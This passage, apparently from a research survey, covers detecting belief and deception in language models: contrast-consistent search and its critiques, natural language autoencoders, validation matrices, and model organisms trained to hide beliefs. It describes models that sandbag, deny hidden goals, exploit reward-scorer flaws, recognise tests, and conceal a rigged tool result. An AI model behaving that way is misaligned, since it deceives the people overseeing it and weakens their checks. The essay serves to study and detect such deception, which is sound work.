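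Role-play also makes labels uncertain. MASK, a collection of tests for honesty in language models, includes a prompt in which the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but in the style of a short story, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, any more than a novelist is. When they asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often suggested AI safety researchers. They acknowledge that asking how realistic a prompt is may itself make the model notice that the prompt is artificial.

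Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and then had difficulty getting it to admit otherwise. After MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini when asked to stop role-playing. It also didn't persist in the same way when told to "pretend" to be Qwen, so they think obedience to the prompt doesn't fully explain the result. If Gemini's belief about its identity changed, then "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. Someone who identifies belief with knowledge stored in training would still call it a lie, which is the same disagreement as in the case of Barry the tour guide.

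Each of these difficulties introduces another property that a probe could detect instead of the intended one. If a dataset's deceptive examples all come from role-play and its honest examples all come from ordinary conversation, "deceptive" and "role-playing" apply to the same examples, so a probe that detects one also detects the other in that dataset.

### Five ways around the labelling problem

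Smith and colleagues consider five ways to avoid these difficulties and conclude that each helps but none is enough.

A researcher could look for statements that the model knows to be false, without asking about its motives. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. But to label them, the researcher still has to know what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line in a story counts. Smith and colleagues suggest that a perfect detector of known falsehoods would also catch every case of strategic deception. This seems too strong, since people can mislead each other with true statements, and the loan model's summaries may have done the same.

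Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When that text contains a plan to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But a researcher who relies on written plans will label every example without one as honest. The label "deceptive" then covers the same examples as "wrote about deceiving", so a probe that responds to words about deception will pass a test based on those labels. Smith and colleagues expect this to matter more if future models can plan a deception without writing it down.

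Another option is to give a model a false belief, for instance by training it on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true. If this works, the researcher knows what the model believes and can label its lies accordingly. But training doesn't always implant the belief, so someone has to check, and the check faces the same uncertainties about role-play and context. Checking is harder if the model is also trained to conceal the belief, because it no longer states the belief when asked. Beliefs that also affect other behaviour are more promising. For example, a model that has learned to think its user is a woman may write differently for that user even if it never says so.

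Researchers could instead study models that do real tasks, such as writing software. Actions provide evidence that conversation lacks, because a model might report that a program works and then act as if it doesn't. Misleading behaviour in real tasks also has more possible explanations, including confusion and habits learned from rewards.

The remaining option is to train a detector on simple examples and hope that it works on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but point out that nobody could show that it did without some reliable examples of strategic deception. A company would, they add, want such evidence before delaying a product because of a probe.

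Much of their pessimism comes from treating belief as a pattern in behaviour. With an animal, a researcher can usually assume it wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the goals are uncertain too, so many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour. A researcher who thinks beliefs are internal states could use activations as further evidence, but not the output of the probe whose labels are in question.

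Their standard is also demanding because their target is demanding. Someone checking whether a customer-service model's answers contradict its own records doesn't have to determine whether it planned to mislead. Labels based on known falsehoods could be enough for that purpose.

### Designs that separate rival labels

Jayabahu's solution was to include examples where the rival labels differ. The researcher has to think of the rivals before collecting the data. They can then label every example for each rival, calculate d, and score the same probe against each set of labels on the examples where the labels differ.

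The best value of d is 0.5, because a probe that reads the rival property perfectly is then right only half the time, and so is one that reverses it. Jayabahu's mixture of ally and rival rounds comes close to that value. Fitting the probe on rival rounds alone would not have worked, because the truth is always the opposite of the prescribed answer in those rounds. A probe that reversed the prescribed answer would score as well as one that read the truth.

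The changing letter code also rules out another explanation, that the probe detects which letter the model is about to write. If K always meant 1, a probe fitted on ally rounds could succeed that way, but not when K means 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the others.

Negation can serve a similar purpose in ordinary sentences. Jayabahu cites the work of Bürger and colleagues (2024) as the closest precedent. They found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative sentences mixes truth with whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not in France" separated the two.

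To separate deception from role-play, a researcher would need all four of the following kinds of example.

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | a spy in a story tells an ally the truth | a spy in a story lies to an enemy |
| Real task | a coding model reports that a test failed | a coding model conceals that a test failed |

A dataset with only the top right and bottom left cells would have the problem described above. Filling the top left cell is easy, since fictional characters can tell the truth. The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill, because someone has to decide whether the model was deceiving, confused or acting out of habit.

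The number of cells doubles with each yes-or-no property, so three properties need eight cells and five need 32. Covering every cell rules out each listed property, along with combinations such as "deceptive in a story", but, as with control tasks, the probe could still be reading a property that nobody listed. Jayabahu's separation of the labels also depended on controlling the game, because the experimenter knew the secret bit and could collect as many false answers as necessary. A developer who monitors a new model may have no confirmed deceptive examples. If the model has already deceived someone without being caught, the examples that would separate truth from the expected answer are labelled "honest" in the developer's data.

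## Finding a state by its structure instead of by labels

A developer who has no confirmed examples of deception might try to fit a probe without labels. One requirement for belief is coherence between a statement and its negation, and the developer can test for this without labels. If few other things in a network have this structure, searching for it might be enough to find the model's beliefs.

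### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They answer each yes-or-no question both ways, which gives a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the network's activation for each version. One obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that outputs p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, choosing the weights that minimise the average over all pairs of

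loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, consistency, penalises a pair whose probabilities do not add up to 1. The second term, confidence, penalises giving both members of the pair a probability near 0.5. The table shows the loss for different outputs on one pair.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
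| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe could minimize the loss by always outputting 0.5 if there were no confidence term, or 0 if there were no consistency term. The probe answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This average is 0.85 in the first row, so the answer is "yes". In the last row the answer is "no" but the loss is the same, so the loss cannot determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, which uses the correct answers and means that no probe can score below 50%. They also describe how conjunctions could, in principle, identify the ends without labels. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, which should fall at the "false" end.

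Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe fitted with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would hope if CCS read knowledge stored in the model. However, they found that models behaved much the same when the answers at the start were correct, so the extra text itself, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered the accuracy.

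A simpler method takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It uses neither term of the loss, yet it was 70.1% accurate. Most of the success therefore seems to have come from the contrast pairs rather than from the logic of belief built into the loss.

### Why consistency did not single out truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on simple facts and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. These averages add up to almost 1, so the probe satisfied the consistency term by detecting the negation,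 even though subtracting the averages should have hidden it.

The outputs are not degrees of belief either, because fitting pushes them towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure. A pair of outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 reduce the loss to 0.0001.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that no coherence test of this kind could isolate truth. For any property P of a sentence x,

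Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

"True and commonly believed" and its opposite are as coherent together as "true" and "false" are, but the example doesn't quite fit CCS, which compares a sentence with its negation. If a sentence is true but few people believe it, neither it nor its negation is "true and commonly believed", so a probe for that property would output 0 for both and get a loss of 1. "Most people believe this" is a better rival to "true" because it gives opposite values to a sentence and its negation whenever a majority takes one side.

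In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by dividing the questions in two in any way, even by coin toss. Suppose a coin is tossed for each question, and h is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because one of its two outputs is always 0.

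Their second theorem shows that any probe can be modified to give any desired set of answers without changing its loss. On each question where the desired answer differs from the probe's, the modification replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The theorem requires a small correction to the original loss, which favours low outputs. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, but flipping them to 0.1 and 0.8 lowers it to 0.02.

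The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they are linear or that fitting would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies, though they did well on other topics.

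It is less clear that these probes read what Alice believes. The researchers point out that the probe in the second experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer. The prompt also describes her as an expert whom everyone copies, so a model that accepted the prompt would have some reason to agree with her. In either case, training with this loss did not produce a probe for the review's sentiment, although the activations also contained it.

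Choosing a prompt was also a problem. On questions about common misconceptions, the probes for Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally. No principle determines which prompt best elicits a model's knowledge, and choosing the one that gives the most accurate probe requires the labels the method was meant to avoid.

Later work tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference within the pairs, and the next most prominent need not be knowledge. Better processing might well remove distractions like "Banana". But Farquhar and colleagues doubted that more consistency rules would separate a model's beliefs from those of a person it is simulating, since that person's beliefs can be just as consistent. Burns had suggested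 that a network would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues replied that it is useful for a model trained on internet text to keep track of what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Even if the list were short, researchers would need something other than consistency to choose from it.

### Defining a state by its place in a theory

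The idea behind CCS is much older than language models. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to state a theory without its theoretical terms. Take a very small theory of belief: seeing someone poison a drink causes the belief that it is poisoned, and this belief and the desire to live together cause a person to refuse the drink. Its Ramsey sentence replaces the belief and the desire with variables. There are states X and Y such that seeing someone poison a drink causes X, and X and Y together cause a person to refuse it. In general, a theory T with theoretical terms t and already understood terms o becomes

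∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ, o₁, …, oₘ)

where ∃ means "there exists". The belief is then whatever state fills the place of X. This looks like a way out of the coordination problem, because a researcher has to recognise poison and refusal but not belief.

In a post written for a research team, Kaarel Hänni proposed finding many concepts in networks by searching for their structure, which he called their shape. The method is to write down the relations that a concept should satisfy, then look for a feature of the network that satisfies them. CCS does this with a very short theory, which requires only that a feature take opposite values for a statement and its negation and avoid the middle of its range. Hänni suggested longer theories, such as one that includes the rules of inference or all the laws of probability. The team had not yet tried most of them.

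One suggestion was to look for a model's desires. Suppose a lottery ticket wins a bicycle with probability 0.25 and a violin with probability 0.75. If U is how much the model values something, then

U(ticket) = 0.25 × U(bicycle) + 0.75 × U(violin)

Hänni acknowledges that this equation has a serious weakness, because the average of any quantity satisfies it. If the bicycle weighs 12 kg and the violin 0.4 kg, the ticket's expected weight is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 3.3 kg. A search for the model's desires could therefore find a representation of the prize's expected weight instead.

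Decision theorists measure belief and desire in people in a similar way. Ramsey worked out how to infer both from choices, and Leonard Savage later gave the approach its standard form. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain rules, there is exactly one set of probabilities that, together with a scale of values, represents the person as always choosing the option with the higher expected value. The structure of the person's preferences therefore seems to fix their beliefs completely.

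But it does so only if a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Suppose someone is indifferent between winning an umbrella if it rains and winning it if it stays dry.

| Interpretation | Probability of rain | Value if it rains | Probability of dry weather | Value if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather does not affect the umbrella's value | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Umbrella is worth more in the rain | 0.2 | 25 | 0.8 | 6.25 |

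Both interpretations give each bet an expected value of 5. Rescaling the value of every other prize in the same way makes them agree about all the person's choices, even though the person thinks rain has a 50% chance under one and a 20% chance under the other. Only an assumption about what people value can decide between the two interpretations. Even so, choices constrain belief more than CCS does, because beliefs cause choices, whereas the CCS loss only relates the probe's outputs to each other.

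### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman identified the general problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), a review of Bertrand Russell. Russell held that we can know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related but not what the relations are. Newman replied that such knowledge is almost empty. Suppose someone claims that some relation links Ann, Ben, Cho and Dev in a chain. The list of pairs (Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cho), (Cho, Dev) is such a relation, even if it has nothing to do with height, age or friendship. The claim is therefore true of any four people, and we learn from it only that there are four of them.

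William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman later turned Newman's argument against Ramsey sentences. According to Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, they held that a theory's Ramsey sentence adds little to the claim that the theory fits what people observe. That claim still goes beyond how many things exist, and *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) calls it a confusion to say otherwise. For example, the Ramsey sentence about poisoned drinks would be false if nobody who saw the poison refused the drink. Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?* defends Russell more directly, arguing that Newman never showed that claims about structure are uninformative.

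The coin-toss theorem is Newman's objection applied to CCS. A list of questions marked heads or tails satisfies the loss for the same reason that an arbitrary list of pairs satisfies the claim about the chain. A linear probe has less freedom than a list because it has to compute its outputs from activations, but with few training pairs it can still fit almost any marking. What it learns from coin tosses doesn't apply to new questions, so its loss on held-out pairs would normally be higher. Held-out pairs can therefore expose an arbitrary marking, but not a probe for Alice's opinion, which is just as easy to read in new prompts.

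Hänni expected that strange, unnatural features might fit a short theory and proposed considering only features that the network has learned to use. Newman had anticipated a similar reply, that only important relations count, and thought it much harder to defend than the claim that some relations are real and others fictitious. The reply is more promising for networks, because researchers can investigate which features a network computes. But the restriction excludes coin tosses without necessarily excluding Alice's beliefs, since a network that predicts people's writing may well have learned a feature for what the writer believes.

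Another option is to label a few known cases, such as "2 + 2 = 4" as true. Hänni treats each label as one more constraint and suggests that a concept is natural for a model if a few constraints are enough to find it. Even one label can show which end of the scale means "true", and others can rule out a feature that tracks the beliefs of a character who gets sums wrong. But many CCS probes detected the word "Banana" without any labels, so a feature that is easy to find may just be prominent.

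Researchers can also add rules about what should change a belief. One rule is that adding a random word to the end of a prompt should not change it, which excludes "Banana". Another is that the opinion of someone known to answer at random should not change it, which excludes Alice if the prompt describes her that way. "Most people believe this" would pass both tests. To exclude it, a researcher needs questions that most people get wrong and some reason to think the model knows better. The researcher then has to judge what the model believes, as with labels. Each added rule excludes some rivals, but it also makes the result depend on more assumptions about belief.

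### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispense with a chosen concept altogether. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to h:

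loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

The verbalizer's text can help researchers find faults in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The text mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

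The loss doesn't require the text to describe thoughts, or even to make sense. If the verbalizer wrote "banana" wherever it now writes "reward", and the reconstructor treated "banana" as it now treats "reward", the loss would be the same. This is Newman's problem again, and it arose in some early runs, where the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to read a passage and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the passage stops. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer therefore starts with one model's theory of what another model is thinking, and later training keeps the style of those summaries. There is some evidence that the words keep roughly their ordinary meanings.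 Paraphrasing the verbalizer's text, reordering it or translating it into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which would be surprising if the two models were using a private code.

The verbalizer's text also contains many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They could show this only for claims about the passage, because anyone can check those by reading it. It is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

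Another difficulty is that the verbalizer can produce information from its own memory as well as from the activation. The researchers tested the method on a model organism trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, and the verbalizer's text sometimes named the study. The verbalizer's own training included none of those documents, but it started as a copy of the model that had been trained on them. The activation may have encoded the study itself, or it may have encoded something related that led the verbalizer to recall the study. Testing a verbalizer copied from a model that had never been trained on the documents would help to distinguish these explanations, because it could not supply the study from memory.

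Even accurate text from a verbalizer needs interpretation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Their conclusion assumes that a plan to deceive should appear before the deceptive act. Someone who thinks a model can deceive without planning ahead could read the same text as evidence of deception.

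The text can also be evidence of what the model uses. When a prompt asked for an odd number but said that even numbers earned a reward, Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, reconstructed the activation and used the difference to steer the model, which then gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the text captured something about the reward than changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a poem would be, because the edit did not simply insert the desired answer. But the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the result did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

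The researchers' most ambitious claim is about whether a model believes it is being tested. They accept that this belief is unobservable, so they change the situation in ways that should affect it and check whether the text changes too. They count a conversation as showing awareness if the text at any of 50 sampled tokens does. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations showed awareness by this measure, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own output. The rate was 4% in conversations from ordinary use of Anthropic's coding tool. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate of measured awareness, and steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the rate in the expected direction.

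The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each text had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of conversations would trigger at least one in 50 tries. The 4% figure suggests false alarms are much rarer than that. The authors recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

A change in the expected direction also doesn't show what the text describes. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, but a model could recognise the style of GPQA, a well-known set of science questions for testing models, without believing that anyone is testing it. More realistic prompts look less like tests, so they would reduce signs of both the recognition and the belief. The two coding conversations that triggered false alarms were about designing evaluations, so testing was their subject even though nobody was testing the model.

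## Comparing the probe with evidence its labels did not supply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no labels for whether a model believed someone was testing it, so they changed the situation and checked whether their measure changed with it. Researchers can check a labelled probe in a similar way, by comparing its output with evidence whose reliability doesn't depend on the labels. For a lie probe fitted to instructions such as "be deceptive", that evidence might come from how the same model answers when nobody gives it a reason to lie.

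### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists have long had a standard layout for these comparisons. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, started from the principle that researchers usually validate a test by confirming its results with a different procedure. But a test can also agree too closely with tests of other traits. If scores on an anxiety questionnaire match scores on a vanity questionnaire more closely than they match a doctor's rating of anxiety, the anxiety questionnaire may mostly measure how people fill in questionnaires.

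The matrix needs at least two traits and two methods, with a score for every combination. Suppose a researcher wants to measure lying and uncertainty in a language model. One method is to fit a probe for each trait, using answers the model gave when instructed to lie, be honest, sound sure or sound unsure. The other is to ask the same question many times in a neutral conversation, and record how often these answers contradict the original one (for lying) and how much they differ from each other (for uncertainty). In this invented example, the four scores have the following correlations.

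| | Lying, by probe | Uncertainty, by probe | Lying, by questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, by probe | 0.80 | | |
| Lying, by questioning | 0.35 | 0.00 | |
| Uncertainty, by questioning | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, use the matrix to ask whether scores for the same trait correlate strongly across methods, whether they correlate more strongly than scores for different traits, and whether scores for different traits correlate more than expected when they share a method. Here the two scores for lying correlate at only 0.35, while the two probes, which should read different traits, correlate at 0.80. The probes mostly read something about their method, perhaps how strongly the model reacts to any instruction about its manner.

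A simple model shows how little of the probe's score comes from lying. Write each score, scaled to have a variance of 1, as

score = a · state + m · method + noise

and suppose that lying and uncertainty vary independently and that the two methods have nothing in common. The two probe scores then share only the method, so their correlation is m² (if the method affects both equally). The two scores for lying share only the state, so their correlation is a · a′, where a′ is the weight of lying in the questioning score.

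Since m² is 0.80, lying accounts for at most 0.20 of the variance in the probe's score. The method accounts for 0.10 of the variance in the questioning scores, so a′² is at most 0.90, and a² is at least 0.35² / 0.90, or 0.14. Lying therefore accounts for between 14% and 20% of the variance in the probe's score, while the method accounts for 80%.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If the model really is less certain when it lies, part of the 0.80 comes from the states themselves. The methods may also share an error. Suppose obscure questions raise both the probe's score and the number of contradictions, with weights s and s′. The correlation between the two scores for lying becomes

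a · a′ + s · s′

The value could then be 0.35 even if a is 0 and the probe detects nothing about lying. To rule this out, the researcher would have to hold obscurity fixed or find a third method that obscurity doesn't affect.

Shared errors can be large. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that use numerical summaries of a model's text to find sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed several models but 2% when the comparison stayed within one model, because they had learned which model was writing. Two detectors with this same error could have agreed almost perfectly on the mixed test.

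Desai and colleagues found method effects in ordinary AI tests too. They compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, and in some cases benchmarks with the same format ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks for the same concept did. They also point out that few benchmarks have been validated at all, so agreement with one of them proves little. Probes have the same problem, because there is no established lie detector to compare them with.

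### One state, 36 pairs of prompts

The wording of the prompts behind a probe is also part of its method. To find out whether a model recognises a test, researchers often average its activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that look like ordinary use, then take the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside each.

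Two directions computed from the same pair of prompts on different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.3749. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity close to 0, so the 36 directions have something in common, but most of each one comes from the wording of its prompts.

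The wording of the prompts also changed whether larger models appeared to recognise tests better. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 test and non-test items, then correlated the scores with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. Three pairs with the same evaluation prompt, but different prompts for ordinary use, gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave positive correlations, suggesting that larger models recognise tests better, and 15 gave negative ones. Two published studies had disagreed on this point, and both results fall within Noël's range. Four models are few for a correlation, but the slopes largely repeated when Noël split the items in half, and two other model families also showed trends in both directions.

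Psychologists use generalizability theory for measurements that depend on choices like these. It divides the variance of the scores by source and asks how well a comparison would survive a different set of choices. In simplified form,

coefficient = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘₚ/nₚ + Vₘᵢ/nᵢ + V_rest/(nₚnᵢ))

Here Vₘ is the variance between models, Vₘₚ is the variance that arises because models react differently to different prompts, and Vₘᵢ is the same for items. The numbers of prompts and items are nₚ and nᵢ. The models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in Noël's data, and the coefficient for one pair of prompts was 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Adding prompts without limit would raise the coefficient to 0.541, but adding items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, because the large term Vₘₚ would still be divided by 1.

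More prompts would make the score more repeatable but would not remove an error that all the prompts share. In the usual scoring set, the test items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the non-test items are real requests from users. Noël found that surface form alone separates much of the set, and that even directions carrying no information about evaluation recovered a substantial part of the published scores. This problem affects all 36 directions because Noël scored them on the same items.

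The variance figures come from four models of at most 7 billion parameters. They are evidence against using a single pair of prompts to compare models. Noël does not claim that models fail to represent being tested.

### Model organisms with verified beliefs

A model organism that lies on cue may not offer better evidence, even though its makers know what they trained it to hide. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may say it out of habit rather than to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of existing model organisms in *Did you lie?* and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In the blog version, they report that the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, a common starting point for such organisms, falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar behaviour on 17%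 to 27% of questions.

They built 13 model organisms from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some secretly treat the user as female, some as male, and others invent citations or deliberately do badly at maths. The researchers described each behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's answers, made small corrections, and trained the model on the answers with the prompt removed. The resulting models mention the secret in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, but deny it in the answer.

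Cooney and colleagues removed examples whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. They had trained the models on these chains of thought, so the reasoning could have become a habit. They therefore also gave some of the models new tasks that need the belief but don't ask about it. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of such cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

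The study compared two probes and two other detectors. The Apollo probe reads the model's activations while it answers. The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is then asked whether it lied. Another detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the model's responses to 50 unrelated questions. The scores below are medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

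| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the chain of thought, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to be better at detecting prompted lies from the more capable models.

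The Apollo probe's score fell to 0.52, but its AUROC of 0.75 suggests that much of the fall came from a cut-off that suited the organisms badly. The researchers had set it so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies. The DYL probe seems to have failed for a different reason. It scored 0.85 when the researchers produced the gender behaviour with a prompt instead of training, so training probably changed something the probe relied on.

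The probes' labels came from instructions to lie or be honest, while the evidence of belief came from written reasoning and translations, so a mistake in the labels would not automatically appear in the evidence. The detector that reads the chain of thought is not independent of this evidence, because the written reasoning was also used to select the lies. Suppose 40 of 100 lies leave a trace in the written reasoning, and researchers keep only those 40. A detector that catches those 40 but would miss the other 60 still scores perfectly. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their selection partly explains the detector's result.

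They also describe a more general circularity. Verifying an organism's belief is a form of lie detection, so its makers can build tests only from lies that some method can detect. When the belief appears in the visible answer, the translations avoid the judge's advantage, but they show only that the model uses the belief while translating. The study's definition requires the model to hold the belief at the moment of the denial, and the best evidence about that moment is the chain of thought.

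### Truth probes during role-play

Prompted lies have their own weakness, because a prompt that assigns a role may change what the model believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares a truth probe with separate tests of behaviour while models play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin in 1882. The probe was trained on true and false statements of modern fact. The researchers applied it to falsehoods the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and to others on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds of statement are false today, so their truth can't explain a difference in the probe's output.

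For the behavioural tests, the researchers inserted a claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They recorded whether the model defended the claim and whether it relied on the claim when answering a later question. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

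| Training | Shift in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character talking | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training in the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave more broadly. The row for emergent misalignment uses different statements from the others, including denials of historical atrocities, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Prompts alone reliably produced the characters but barely changed the model's representation of truth, as one would expect if the model had kept its stored knowledge while playing a part.

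Probe scores also weakly predicted whether models would defend individual claims when challenged. Models defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was 0.21, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. A plausible falsehood might score higher on the probe and be easier to defend for reasons unrelated to belief, but the researchers report that the relationship remained when they used the change in each claim's score during training instead of the score itself.

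The challenge is also an imperfect measure of belief. The misaligned Llama model defended ordinary truths only 35% of the time, so giving way under pressure doesn't show that a model disbelieves a claim. Comparisons within one model are more informative. The models trained on examples of a character defended 65% of the truths their character knew, 14% of its mistaken beliefs and 0.5% of the matched falsehoods. These observations can't show whether the probe's direction contributes to the role. Researchers would have to test that by removing the direction.

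### Eight probes and fifteen false outlooks

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave three models personas that reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what it says consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question under the assistant prompt to establish this, and kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. The final dataset has 8,916 responses.

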